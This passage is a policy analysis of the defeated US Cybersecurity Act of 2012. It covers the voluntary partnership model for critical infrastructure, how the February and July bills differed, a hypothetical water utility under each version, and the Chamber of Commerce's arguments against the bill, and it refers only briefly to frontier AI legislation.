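# The defeat of the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, the voluntary measures that replaced it, and what they imply for frontier AI legislation

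## How was the security of privately owned infrastructure governed before 2012?

The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 was a United States Senate bill to set security standards for the computer systems behind the country's critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, such as power, water, pipelines and banking, whose loss would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The sponsors introduced the bill on 14 February 2012 with mandatory requirements (the February bill). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, led a lobbying campaign against it, and on 19 July the sponsors introduced a revised version with voluntary practices and incentives (the July bill). The Senate blocked that version twice. In February 2013, President Barack Obama signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework of security practices. Congress now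 faces a similar choice about frontier AI, the most capable general AI models. By late 2026, the federal government had voluntary measures in place, and binding bills were still pending.

Private companies own most American infrastructure. Since 1998, the federal government had mostly asked them to protect it and seldom ordered them to, an arrangement the February bill would have changed.

### Why private ownership is a public problem

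A company that runs a pipeline pays the whole cost of securing it. If an attack shuts the pipeline down, the company loses revenue and pays for repairs, but much of the damage falls on others, such as drivers and airlines that can't get fuel and factories that have to stop work. Economists call a loss that falls on people who had no part in the decision an externality.

An owner can have good financial reason not to adopt a security measure that would benefit the public as a whole. Suppose a measure costs *C* a year and lowers the yearly chance of a major outage by *p*, and an outage would cost the owner *L* and everyone else *E*. The owner gains only if *C* is less than *pL*, while the public as a whole, including the owner, gains if *C* is less than *p(L + E)*. In a hypothetical case, the measure costs $2 million a year and lowers the risk by one percentage point, and an outage would cost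 the owner $50 million and outsiders $1 billion. The owner would spend $2 million a year to save an expected $0.5 million, although the measure would save the country as a whole an expected $10.5 million.

Most later policy descends from a federal study, *Critical Foundations* (1997), by the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection. *Critical Foundations* described owners as weighing the cost of disruption against the cost of security. It also recognised that connections between systems increase the risk, because a routine disturbance in one network can cascade into a regional outage, and an attacker can enter a well-guarded network through a badly guarded one connected to it. A company's spending on security therefore also helps protect the companies connected to it, and some of its own risk comes from companies it does not control.

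Private ownership is only part of the explanation. Public bodies own most water systems, and a town with a tight budget can neglect security as easily as a company can. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found weaknesses in the corporate network of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power producer, that could have led to disruption of its control systems (GAO, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2011). Owners also have a good deal to lose from an outage, and the commissioners counted on that.

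They put more weight on ignorance than on incentives. Owners said they knew too little about the threats to decide what to spend, and officials complained that owners withheld what they knew. In a 1997 survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, only 17 percent of respondents who had suffered an attack had reported it to law enforcement. Companies feared that disclosure would damage their reputations and competitive position, expose them to lawsuits, or invite federal regulation.

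A company may spend too little on security because it does not know the danger, or because the loss would fall on others. Telling it about the danger will lead it to spend more in the first case, but gives it no reason to do so in the second. Federal policy after 1997 mostly addressed the first problem.

### The partnership model

President Bill Clinton created the commission by executive order in July 1996. The order provided for ten members from the federal government and ten from outside it, according to the Department of Commerce (1997). The commissioners included people from AT&T, IBM, the railroads' trade association and a California power company. They found no evidence of an impending cyber attack that could cripple the country's infrastructure, but they found that the means to carry one out were cheap and widespread, and they urged action before a crisis. They argued that partnerships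 would be more effective and efficient than legislation or regulation, because owners understood their own systems and had experience restoring service after outages, and because law changed much more slowly than technology. They deliberately left existing regulation nearly unchanged.

Clinton turned this advice into policy in The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998). He gave each sector a lead agency, such as the Treasury for banking, the Environmental Protection Agency for water and the Department of Energy for electric power. A senior official from the agency was to work with a "sector coordinator" chosen from industry after discussion with the companies. Together they would help assess the sector's vulnerabilities, recommend a plan to remove the serious ones, and prepare to detect attacks and restore service. The goal was for the country to be able, within five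 years, to protect its critical infrastructure from deliberate attacks that would do significant damage.

The directive also encouraged companies to set up an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, where they could pool reports of threats and break-ins, remove identifying details, and share the results with one another and the government. Industry would design the centre. Clinton suggested modelling it on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which gathers data from many outside bodies. He wanted the ISAC to have no regulatory or police function, presumably because companies that fear regulation are unlikely to report their weaknesses to a regulator. The directive described a single centre, but individual sectors formed their own.

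Clinton made market incentives the "first choice" and reserved regulation for "a material failure of the market" to protect Americans' health, safety or well-being. Even then, agencies were to consider alternatives such as economic incentives before regulating directly. He did not say how to establish that the market had failed. If the argument about outside losses is right, the market was failing from the start, but the failure would stay hidden until a serious attack.

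After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government changed the bureaucracy more than the principle. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in November 2002, President George W. Bush issued a new directive in December 2003, and his administration published a national plan in June 2006 (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-7* (2003) made DHS the overall coordinator and renamed the lead agencies "sector-specific agencies". A sector agency, for short, is the federal department or agency responsible for one infrastructure sector. These agencies were to collaborate with companies, conduct or facilitate vulnerability assessments, and encourage good risk management. The directive did not alter agencies' powers under existing law, so an agency without authority to regulate a sector's computer security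 still had none.

Under the national plan, sector coordinating councils took over the role of representing industry. Owners and operators, or their trade associations, formed these councils voluntarily, and each worked with a government coordinating council of federal, state, local and tribal agencies. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council gave the two sides a legal framework for joint discussions, according to an annual report hosted by CISA (2009), the agency that later inherited this work.

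By 2009 there were 18 sectors. In the preface to that year's *National Infrastructure Protection Plan*, Michael Chertoff, then secretary of the Department of Homeland Security, called the arrangement "largely voluntary". The plan recognized that the market did not always supply incentives for security, and it sought to create them and to encourage companies to do more than their business needs already justified. It proposed better threat information, joint exercises, early consultation, research support, and appeals to corporate leaders on grounds of national security. Some of these measures lower a company's cost of protection, but none addresses the problem of outside losses by making the company pay for the harm that an outage does to others.

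GAO examined seven sectors in 2011 and found plenty of cybersecurity guidance, but DHS and the other sector agencies had not identified which guidance was most applicable or most widely used in each sector. A company that wanted to improve its security voluntarily could therefore have trouble working out which guidance to follow.

### Sectors with binding rules

Alongside the partnership, some sectors were subject to federal requirements for the security of privately owned computer systems and data. GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) lists 34 such requirements reported by the agencies responsible for the 18 sectors, each with at least one means of enforcement. Seventeen applied to banking and finance. Eight sectors had none, including telecommunications and information technology, on which the others depend. GAO did not search independently for requirements the agencies had overlooked,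 so the true number may have been higher.

Bulk electricity, meaning generation and high-voltage transmission, had the most developed regime outside finance. According to a later GAO summary, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry-run standards body, developed mandatory cybersecurity standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, its federal overseer, approved them. Eight such standards were in force by 2008. Companies had to control physical and electronic access to their control systems, train staff, report security incidents and prepare to recover from them.

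The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required nuclear plant licensees to defend against cyber attacks that could release radiation, and it ordered each plant to develop a cybersecurity programme. It could fine a licensee up to $100,000 a day for a violation, and it could suspend or revoke the licence.

The rule for chemical sites most closely resembled what the Senate would debate in 2012. DHS set "risk-based performance standards", which specified the security results required of facilities it judged to be high-risk. Each facility had to choose its own measures to deter cyber sabotage, for instance by keeping intruders away from critical process controls, and write them into a site security plan.

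Rules in other sectors were limited. A 2002 law required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their vulnerability to attack, including that of their computers, and to keep an emergency plan. GAO described no requirement in that law to fix the weaknesses found in an assessment. The only rule in the commercial facilities sector, which includes office buildings, stadiums and theme parks, covered computer controls at gaming operations on Indian land. One of the two transportation rules required protective enclosures around control systems at liquefied natural gas facilities. Counting ten of 18 sectors as regulated therefore overstates federal coverage.

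By 2012, regulation of these sectors had shown that Congress and the agencies could impose security duties on private owners in dangerous industries without taking over their operations. It also gave those industries a reason to resist a new law, since DHS might add a second set of requirements.

### Stuxnet and the bills of 2009 to 2011

In July 2010 security researchers identified Stuxnet, an unusually sophisticated malicious program. It sought out industrial control systems and altered their code to change the processes they ran. Most analysts believe that its target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet showed that software could do physical damage, and similar control systems ran American power stations and waterworks. GAO listed Stuxnet alongside other incidents. In February 2011 news media reported that hackers had stolen valuable proprietary information from six American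 and European energy companies, and that June a major bank disclosed a breach that exposed hundreds of thousands of customers. The Director of National Intelligence testified in 2011 that the volume of malicious software had more than tripled since 2009.

None of these incidents cut off power or water to Americans. As in 1997, the case for legislation rested on what attackers could do, and opponents could answer that the market had not yet visibly failed.

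By then the Senate had been working on legislation for two years. In April 2009 Jay Rockefeller, the Democratic chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Olympia Snowe, a Republican from Maine, introduced a cybersecurity bill. It would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, set security standards that extended to private critical infrastructure. Their first draft would also have let the president limit or shut down internet traffic to compromised critical networks in an emergency.

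The next bill included a similar power. In June 2010 Joe Lieberman, an independent from Connecticut who chaired the Homeland Security Committee, introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act with Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, and Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware. They proposed a cyber office in the White House and a national cybersecurity centre, which would issue security requirements for the most critical systems. The press paid more attention to section 249, which journalists called the "kill switch". It would let the president declare a national cyber emergency and impose emergency measures on covered infrastructure.

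Lieberman called the charge "total misinformation" and said the government should never take over the internet. He then weakened his case by saying on CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that the United States needed the same ability. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups asked how officials would decide which communications systems were critical and what would protect free speech during an emergency. The sponsors replied that the bill narrowed broad powers over telecommunications that presidents already had.

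The term "kill switch" exaggerated what the bill's text allowed. The power applied to designated infrastructure, and the measures had to be the least disruptive feasible. They lapsed after 30 days unless the president extended them. The critics had a stronger case about duration, because the original bill set no limit on the total length of extensions. A later amendment capped the total at 120 days unless Congress approved more. The bill expired at the end of 2010 without a vote in either chamber.

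The Obama administration published its own legislative proposal in May 2011, in response to national security officials' warnings about devastating attacks (Congressional Digest, *Cybersecurity Bill Blocked by Senate Filibuster*, 2012). DHS would have worked with industry to identify the most critical operators, which would have written their own security plans for commercial auditors to assess. DHS could have intervened where an industry's approach was too weak. The administration was asking Congress to impose legal duties, whereas Clinton had preferred voluntary participation.

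Rockefeller's and Lieberman's committees had each approved a bill in the Congress of 2009 and 2010, and in the next Congress they merged the two into the February bill. The sponsors left out the emergency powers and the special White House office "to move the legislative process forward", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Committee Leaders Offer Bipartisan, Comprehensive Bill*. They had therefore given up the most notorious provision before the main fight began, and the remaining dispute was over whether the government should set security standards for private owners.

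### Sixty votes in the Senate of 2012

A majority of senators can pass a bill only after debate on it ends, and Senate rules normally set no time limit on debate. Opponents can filibuster a bill by refusing to let debate end. The Senate can overcome a filibuster through cloture, a vote to close debate. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate waits a day, and then it votes. On legislation, cloture needs the support of three-fifths of all senators, or 60 votes when no seats are vacant, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If cloture succeeds, the Senate can spend up to 30 more hours on the matter before deciding it by simple majority. Opponents can force a cloture vote on the motion to take up a bill and again on the bill itself.

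In 2012 the Senate had 51 Democrats, 47 Republicans, and two independents, including Lieberman, who caucused with the Democrats. Even if the whole majority voted for cloture, the sponsors needed seven Republicans. Collins was one, so they had to find six more.

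## What would the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 have required?

The February and July bills had the same name and much of the same text, but differed mainly in Title I, which covered critical infrastructure. The February version would have let DHS set security requirements for the systems whose failure would do the most harm, and penalise owners who ignored them. The July version would have offered owners benefits for voluntarily meeting similar standards.

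### Which systems the February bill covered

Title I of S. 2105, the first version of the U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), would have given the secretary of homeland security 90 days to assess the risk of a catastrophic cyber incident in every sector and decide which sectors needed attention first. DHS would then have studied the sectors one at a time, starting with the riskiest. The bill required it to consider what attackers could do and wanted to do, how many people an attack might kill or injure, whether a failure would spread to other infrastructure, and how well market forces were driving companies to improve their security. Clinton had reserved regulation for cases of market failure without saying how to identify them, and this study would at least have required officials to look for such a failure.

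Most critical infrastructure would have carried no duties under Title I. The duties applied only to "covered critical infrastructure", meaning the particular systems or assets that the secretary designated. A power company might therefore have had one covered control centre and dozens of substations outside the law. The secretary could designate a system or asset only if damage or unauthorised access to it could reasonably result in one of these outcomes:

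- an interruption of life-sustaining services, such as energy, water, transport, emergency services or food, severe enough to cause "a mass casualty event that includes an extraordinary number of fatalities" or "mass evacuations with a prolonged absence";
- catastrophic economic damage to the United States, including the failure or substantial disruption of a financial market, the incapacitation or sustained disruption of a transportation system, or other systemic, long-term damage to the economy;
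- severe degradation of national security or national security capabilities, including intelligence and defence.

These thresholds concerned the harm an attack could do. DHS did not have to show that an attack was likely.

Two supporters of regulation told Lieberman's committee on 16 February that the thresholds were too high. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency and senior DHS official, argued that courts would have to give effect to every adjective, so a rural electricity provider could escape regulation by showing that an attack on it would kill only an ordinary number of people (Baker 2012, in *Securing America's Future*). James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the most likely attacks would resemble Stuxnet, the 2003 Northeast blackout, or the 2010 stock market "flash crash", none of which,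 he said, had caused casualties or mass evacuations (Lewis 2012, in *Securing America's Future*). He warned that attackers would use the thresholds as a list of targets, since they would go for whatever the law left undefended.

Lewis's examples don't all support him. The economic threshold required no deaths, and a longer flash crash might have met it by substantially disrupting a financial market. *Cybersecurity Act of 2012 and ICS Security* (2012), a post on the industry blog Chemical Facility Security News, points out a clearer gap in the wording on casualties. The deaths or evacuations had to result from an interruption of life-sustaining services. An attack that released toxic gas from a chemical plant could kill many people without interrupting any such service, so on a literal reading it would not have counted. DHS already regulated high-risk chemical sites under another law, so the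 gap was less serious than it looks.

The bill gave DHS 30 days after designating a system to notify the owner and explain the basis for its decision. The owner could ask DHS to review the designation and could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, but had to comply until DHS withdrew the designation or a court overturned it in a final judgment. The bill also required DHS to review its designations at least once a year. Owners could ask DHS to designate their systems.

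### What the February bill required of owners

DHS would have set performance requirements for each sector. Like its standards for chemical sites, these would have specified the security result and let owners choose how to achieve it. DHS would have had to start from existing industry standards and from proposals by owners, standards bodies, and state and local governments. It could have written its own requirements only if none of those was good enough.

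The sponsors also tried to avoid double regulation. DHS could not add requirements where existing regulations demanded an appropriate level of security. The president could exempt infrastructure whose regulator had strong enough rules and enforcement. In *The Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the bill, the sponsors promised to cover only the most critical systems in each sector, and only those that owners were not already securing properly.

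Baker thought performance requirements would be more flexible and more demanding than ordinary regulation. He estimated that a new regulation took two to three years to issue, and that malicious software would go through several generations in that time. A rule that named a particular defence would be out of date by the time it was issued. Under a performance requirement, an owner whose defence stopped working would have to strengthen it, and the government would not need to write a new rule.

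Section 105 turned the requirements into legal duties. DHS had a year to issue regulations under which each owner would:

- choose and install security measures that met the requirements, and tell DHS and the sector's regulator which ones it had chosen;
- keep plans for responding to an incident and for continuing to operate;
- report significant cyber incidents;
- prove compliance every year, either by certifying it in writing or by submitting an assessment from a private assessor whom DHS had approved.

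The regulations also had to provide for civil penalties. The Senate text set no amount, and it allowed a penalty only if an owner violated the section and then failed to correct the violation "in an appropriate timeframe". An owner who had ignored the requirements for years could avoid a penalty by complying promptly once DHS caught the violation. A sector's existing regulator would normally bring the case, but DHS could do so if the sector had no regulator, or if the regulator asked it to or failed to act on a DHS request. Customers and other private parties could not sue to enforce the section.

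Chemical Facility Security News dismissed this as self-certification without effective enforcement, but it misread the bill in claiming that DHS had no right of inspection, so that only a serious attack would expose a false certificate. Section 105 let DHS assess selected systems itself, on grounds that included a reasonable suspicion of non-compliance, and required owners to give assessors reasonable access. The blog's objection that the bill neither set up nor funded an office to enforce the rules was stronger.

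An owner could also get a full exemption from the requirements by showing that its system was already secure enough or that compliance would not substantially improve the system's security. The owner would have to show this again at least every three years.

Owners and operators who complied would have been protected from punitive damages, which courts sometimes award on top of compensation to punish a defendant and deter others. A company would not have had to pay punitive damages for harm directly caused by an attack if it had met the requirements, had proved it or obtained an exemption, and was in substantial compliance when the attack happened. Victims could still have sued it for their actual losses.

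Finally, section 111 would have preempted (overridden) any state or local rule that expressly required comparable cybersecurity practices for covered critical infrastructure. A state could not have set a stricter standard of that kind for the same systems. Its other laws would have remained in force, except where the bill limited punitive damages.

The main weakness of this process was that it was slow. The first assessment had to be finished in 90 days, but the more detailed studies of each sector had no deadline. Baker estimated how long each stage could take if an industry resisted: up to two years for the sector study, one or two for designation, two or three for appeals, two for the performance requirements, and two more to obtain a certificate and take a defiant company to court. He concluded that an owner could delay any new security measure for eight to ten years just by using its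 rights under the bill. His allowance for appeals may be too long, since the bill required owners to comply while they appealed, but a court might have suspended a designation. He proposed an emergency power that would let DHS shorten the procedure when a threat was imminent, but the timing was bad because the sponsors had only just dropped emergency powers for the president.

### The exemption for technology products

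The February bill exempted commercial information technology products, which it defined broadly as commercial items that organise or communicate information electronically. The exemption's stated purpose was to protect innovation in products that American companies sold worldwide.

The exemption for commercial products applied at two stages. First, DHS could not designate a commercial product, or a service supporting it, as covered critical infrastructure, though it could still designate a power plant that ran on such products. Second, when DHS wrote performance requirements, it could not regulate the products or their design, require owners to use or avoid them, or regulate supporting services, including installation, maintenance, repair and training.

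Lewis accepted that DHS should not tell software companies how to write code, but he objected to the exemption for services. Attackers often get in through installation mistakes or through the remote connections that suppliers use for updates and repairs. He called the clause the "Huawei exemption", after the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, because it would have kept regulators away from a foreign supplier's maintenance work. He also gave the example of electricity meters that encrypt data about customers' power use. Encryption depends on unpredictable numbers, but the designers of some meters had saved money by drawing them from a fixed list, so a skilled teenager could have broken the encryption. Lewis said that under the bill no federal agency could have asked for a fix.

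This was probably too strong. DHS could have required the electricity company to protect the data on its meters, and the company could then have demanded better meters from its supplier. But Baker doubted that even this indirect route was safe from challenge. He gave the example of a requirement that operating systems in covered infrastructure be able to authenticate every machine on the network. Such a requirement concerns the security of the whole system, but it also affects which commercial software the owner can buy, so a supplier could have argued that the bill forbade it. Baker thought the industry could reasonably ask for an exemption at one of the two stages, but not at both.

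Baker found a similar gap between owners and operators, since only owners would have had to comply. If a pipeline company hired another firm to run its networks, the duties would have stayed with the pipeline company, which would have had to pass them on by contract. The operator could still have received protection from punitive damages.

### What changed in July

S. 3414, the July version of the U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), had a new Title I, "Public-Private Partnership to Protect Critical Infrastructure". It would have created a National Cybersecurity Council, chaired by the secretary of homeland security, rather than have the Department of Homeland Security act alone. The council's members would have come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies, and the relevant sector agencies and regulators.

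The Council would choose one of its member agencies to assess the risks within 180 days. Participation would be voluntary for companies, and the agency would gain no new power to demand information from them. The Council would then identify categories of "critical cyber infrastructure", such as a type of plant, and the owners in each category. It would have to notify Congress, and the identification would take effect only 60 days later. Owners could challenge their identification under a procedure devised by the Council.

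The July bill was weaker overall, but its thresholds were lower. The sponsors removed the words "an extraordinary number of fatalities" and "a prolonged absence", so a mass casualty event or a mass evacuation was enough. They kept the other adjectives that Baker had criticised and the wording that tied deaths to an interruption of services. They also ended a dispute about industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery, by naming them expressly. Chemical Facility Security News had argued in February that the bill covered only information systems, and a reader had replied that a modern control system contains information technology. The blog's *Analysis of S 3414* (2012) called the July version the first cybersecurity bill the blogger had seen that clearly included control systems.

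Industry would have written the first draft of the standards. Each sector coordinating council would have had 180 days to propose "voluntary outcome-based cybersecurity practices" to address the risks found in the assessment. Like performance requirements, these practices would have specified a result and let the owner choose the method. Within a year of the bill's enactment, the Council would have had to review the proposals, adopt the adequate ones, and make any changes or additions it thought necessary. If a sector proposed nothing, the Council would have written the practices itself. The timetable was awkward because the proposals were due on the same day as the assessment they were meant to address.

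An owner that wanted the programme's benefits could apply for certification by either stating in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it met the practices or submitting a third party's assessment. The Council would have had to certify the owner on receiving either document. If the Council later found that the owner was not meeting the practices, it would have helped the owner correct the problem and, if that failed, revoked the certificate. The bill set no fine for failing to meet the practices.

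Certified owners would get the same kind of protection from punitive damages as under the February bill. They would also get faster security clearances for their staff, priority for technical help, and relevant threat information in real time. The Council could recognise them publicly if they agreed. The bill offered them no money. It ordered a study of whether the government should favour certified owners when buying goods and services, but did not create such a preference.

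The one duty that remained for owners of critical cyber infrastructure was to report significant cyber incidents, whether or not they sought certification. These included failed attempts that, if successful, would have let an attacker steal data essential to operations or defeat an essential control. Title I provided no penalty for failing to report.

Under section 103(g), the most disputed clause in the new title, an agency that regulated the security of critical infrastructure could "adopt the cybersecurity practices as mandatory requirements". If it had not done so within a year of enactment, it had to explain why to Congress and report whether the infrastructure it regulated was secure enough without them. Opponents cited the clause when they said that the bill was voluntary in name only.

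The clause gave regulators no power that they lacked under other laws. Only an agency that already had authority over a sector's computer security could have imposed the practices. But the clause would have put pressure on regulators by giving them a finished set of standards and requiring them to justify not using it. Because the Council had a full year to adopt the practices, a regulator might have had to explain its inaction almost as soon as the practices were ready.

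The July bill also narrowed the exemption for technology products. The Council still could not identify a commercial product as critical cyber infrastructure, and no practice could require a specific product or dictate how a manufacturer designed one. But the sponsors removed a ban that Lewis had objected to, on rules for installation, maintenance and repair. They also addressed Baker's complaint about operators by limiting the protection from punitive damages to owners. Both witnesses therefore got some of the changes they wanted, but the bill's standards were voluntary for owners.

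| | February bill (S. 2105) | July bill (S. 3414) |
|---|---|---|
| Body in charge | DHS | Council of several agencies, with the DHS secretary as chair |
| First risk assessment | Within 90 days | Within 180 days |
| Unit of coverage | Individual systems and assets | Categories of infrastructure, and the owners in each |
| Deaths or evacuations needed | "Extraordinary number of fatalities", or evacuations with "prolonged absence" | Mass casualties or mass evacuations |
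| Owner's challenge | DHS review, then federal court | Procedure left to the Council; no court named |
| Standards | Performance requirements | Voluntary practices, which industry proposes first |
| Duty to meet the standards | Yes, for covered infrastructure | No, unless a regulator uses existing powers to impose them |
| Proof of compliance | Yearly certificate or third-party assessment | Certificate or third-party assessment, only for owners who apply |
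| Sanction | Civil penalty if the owner does not correct a violation in time | Loss of certification |
| Incident reports | Mandatory | Mandatory, with no penalty in Title I |
| Protection from punitive damages | Compliant owners and operators | Certified owners in substantial compliance |
| Technology exemption | Products and supporting services | Products only |
| State security rules | Overrides comparable rules for covered infrastructure | Leaves them in force |

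### A city water utility under both versions

Port Ellery Water is a hypothetical city-owned utility that supplies 800,000 people from a single treatment plant. Computers control its pumps and chlorine dosing, and an outside contractor maintains the software remotely.

Under the February bill, DHS would first have decided how urgently to study the water sector. Suppose it then found that an attacker could wreck the pumps at a city's water plant, and that most residents would have to leave the city for months until replacements arrived. DHS could designate the plant, because this would be a mass evacuation with a prolonged absence. It probably could not do so if the city had a second plant that could supply everyone. An attack that poisoned the water with too much chlorine would be a harder case, because the plant might keep supplying water that made people ill.

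DHS might then have required water utilities to stop an intruder in the office network from reaching the controls for pumps and chlorine. Port Ellery could have met this requirement by completely separating its office and control networks, or by installing a device that let data flow only out of the plant. DHS could not have told the utility which product to buy or regulated the contractor's maintenance work. The utility could, however, have shut the remote connection or put security terms in the contract.

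Each year, the utility would have certified its compliance or submitted an assessor's report. If DHS suspected the certificate was false, it could have sent its own assessors. The utility would have faced a penalty only if it broke the rules and failed to correct the violation in time. If an attack succeeded even though the utility had complied, residents could have sued for their losses but could not have won punitive damages for harm the incident directly caused. A state regulation that expressly required the same separation of networks would no longer have applied to this plant.

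Under the July bill, the Council might have identified large city treatment plants as a category. The utility would have been covered more easily, because a mass evacuation would count even if residents could soon return. The water sector's coordinating council might have proposed the same separation of networks as a voluntary practice, and Port Ellery could have declined to adopt it. The utility would still have had to report an intruder who stole essential data or tried to defeat the plant's essential controls. Any state regulation on the subject would have stayed in force.

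Cost would largely determine whether the utility adopted the practice. In the earlier hypothetical case, a security measure cost $2 million a year and saved the owner an expected $0.5 million. With those figures, the benefits of certification would have to be worth at least $1.5 million a year to the utility for the measure to pay for itself. Threat information and technical help might be worth that much to a utility with few security staff, but the bill did nothing to ensure it. Under the February bill, the utility would have had to meet the requirement even if it lost money by doing so.

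The clause on mandatory adoption would probably have made little difference to Port Ellery. The Environmental Protection Agency was the sector agency for water. GAO's description of the 2002 water law included no duty for utilities to fix the weaknesses they found, so unless the agency had some other authority, it could not have made the practices binding. Electricity companies, by contrast, already had to follow mandatory cybersecurity standards. The clause was therefore more likely to add obligations in sectors that already had some than in sectors the government had no power to regulate.

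### The other titles

Most of the remaining provisions dealt with the government's own computers and staff, and the sponsors changed them less between February and July. The February bill would have moved power over the security of civilian federal networks from the White House budget office to DHS, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Senate Omnibus Cybersecurity Bill Emphasizes Critical Infrastructure Protection, Information-Sharing*. DHS would have issued binding security policies to other agencies and could have ordered them to protect a system under threat.

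The sponsors also wanted to merge three existing DHS offices into a National Center for Cybersecurity and Communications. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Section-by-Section Revised Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), the July version gave the centre a Senate-confirmed director, a deputy from the intelligence agencies and a full-time privacy officer. Other titles in both versions provided for research, scholarships and training, safer government purchasing, and cooperation with foreign governments.

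The title on information sharing mattered most to companies outside Title I. The February version would have let a company monitor its own networks and take defensive measures on them despite federal surveillance laws. The company could also have shared signs of a cyber threat with other companies if it took reasonable steps to protect personal information and did not use what it received to gain a competitive advantage. Both versions provided for "cybersecurity exchanges" to pass threat information between companies and the government. WilmerHale noted that the February bill barred lawsuits over authorised monitoring and over sharing with an exchange, and protected companies that believed in good faith that the law allowed what they did.

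This protection was much broader than Title I's, which covered only punitive damages, and a company did not have to meet any security standard to receive it. Congress returned to information sharing after the bill's defeat and eventually passed a law on it.

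## Who opposed the bill, and were their arguments sound?

Business associations led the opposition and mainly objected to Title I, which set out the security standards. The US Chamber of Commerce was the most influential opponent because it lobbied against both versions of the bill and had allies among the Republican senators whose votes the sponsors needed. Privacy groups objected separately to the title on information sharing.

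### The Chamber's campaign

The Chamber sent Tom Ridge to the Senate hearing of 16 February 2012, two days after the sponsors introduced the bill. Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, chaired the Chamber's National Security Task Force. In his written statement, he opposed the designation of covered infrastructure, the performance requirements, outside audits and mandatory incident reports. He asked Congress to pass an information-sharing law and otherwise improve the existing partnership.

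At the hearing, Collins said the sponsors had responded to the Chamber by exempting owners who were already secure, keeping existing regulators involved, and letting owners choose their own security measures. Ridge said he presumed the Chamber liked the protection from punitive damages, but he still expected the bill to lead to prescriptive rules.

The Chamber stepped up its campaign after the sponsors made the standards voluntary. In the week of 23 July, it urged senators in a letter to vote against opening debate, The Hill reported. In the same letter, it backed a Republican alternative, the SECURE IT Act, according to Next TV's *Rockefeller 'Baffled' by Chamber Opposition to Cybersecurity Bill*. But on 26 July senators voted 84 to 11 to take up the bill.

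The next day Lieberman and other sponsors met the Chamber's representatives and asked them to propose specific wording. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*, four of the sponsors said they were "baffled" and pointed out that in March 2011 the Chamber had co-written a white paper recommending "a menu of market incentives" to encourage companies to adopt more security practices voluntarily. The Chamber was less inconsistent than they implied, because a group can favour incentives and still object to a federal council deciding which practices earn them.

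On 31 July the Chamber wrote to every senator that it "strongly opposes" the bill and might count votes on it in its annual "How They Voted" scorecard, according to the Senate Commerce Committee staff's *Summary of the Feedback on Cybersecurity from “Fortune 500” Companies* (2013). A senator who voted for the bill therefore risked a lower rating from the country's most prominent business lobby. The Chamber also complained that the sponsors had rushed the bill to the floor without a hearing or a committee vote. That was true of the July text, which went straight to the Senate calendar, but the staff replied that two committees had approved the bills it grew out of, after numerous hearings.

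Two allies joined the opposition in the last days of July. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sent Senate leaders its own objections, and Heritage Action, a conservative advocacy group, called for a "no" vote in its *KEY VOTE*. Cloture failed on 2 August, and Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, complained that day that the Chamber's lobbyists were "ruling the place now as far as this legislation goes", according to the Congressional Record.

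The cost of the campaign is unknown. The Chamber spent $66.4 million on lobbying in 2011, according to Bangor Daily News' *U.S. Chamber of Commerce leads defeat of Collins-Lieberman cyber security bill* (2012), a reprinted Los Angeles Times report, but that total covers every issue it worked on. Federal lobbying reports list the bills lobbyists discussed but do not divide the money among them.

Baker, who had testified for the bill, thought the Chamber had negotiated in bad faith. He wrote that it "simply pocketed the concessions" and kept campaigning against the bill (quoted in Wittes 2012, *Stewart Baker on Whom to Blame for the Failure of the Cybersecurity Bill*). But the Chamber had said since February that it wanted an information-sharing law and no new regulation of infrastructure. The sponsors kept offering milder standards, which the Chamber had never asked for.

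### Could rules keep up with attackers?

Ridge told the committee that attackers and technology move faster than any regulator or legislature. This is a good argument against requiring a particular defence, but the February bill would have required results and let owners choose how to achieve them. Scott Charney, a Microsoft vice president who testified at the same hearing, thought this framework was flexible enough to allow for later improvements.

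Ridge had a better argument, which was that requirements that were flexible on paper would become rigid once officials applied them. He cited the chemical-site standards as a warning. After Congress passed the law behind those standards, he said, some members decided it was too weak and called for specific technologies. "A light touch can turn into a stranglehold," he told Collins. However, his evidence was only that some politicians had asked for stricter rules. He said the chemical standards "may become very prescriptive", but he did not name a technology that DHS had forced on a plant.

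He also warned that common rules would make companies' defences alike, so an attacker who got past one company's could get past the others'. The July bill might have had this effect, although companies can meet a shared goal with different defences. The bill directed each sector's coordinating council to recommend "reasonable and cost-effective methods" of meeting every practice, and an owner who wanted to satisfy an assessor cheaply would probably have used those methods. The practices could also have gone three years without a review, so a recommended method might have been out of date before anyone reconsidered it.

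These problems would have mattered most to companies with strong, unusual defences, but the bill did not stop them from doing more than the practices required. A company with weak defences would have gained from copying other companies, even if the resulting defences were uniform and slightly out of date.

### Would compliance displace security?

Bruce Josten, the Chamber's chief lobbyist, argued in the 31 July letter that the bill could make the country less secure by diverting companies' resources from security measures to "meeting government mandates". The Business Roundtable's *BRT CEO Letter to Senate Leaders Regarding Provisions in S. 3414* made the same complaint about "check-the-box" security.

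The argument is plausible because skilled people were scarce. Charney said that trained security professionals were hard to find even in the private sector. If a company already uses its engineers' time well, new paperwork makes it less secure, because an engineer who spends a month documenting a network for an assessor can't spend that month improving it.

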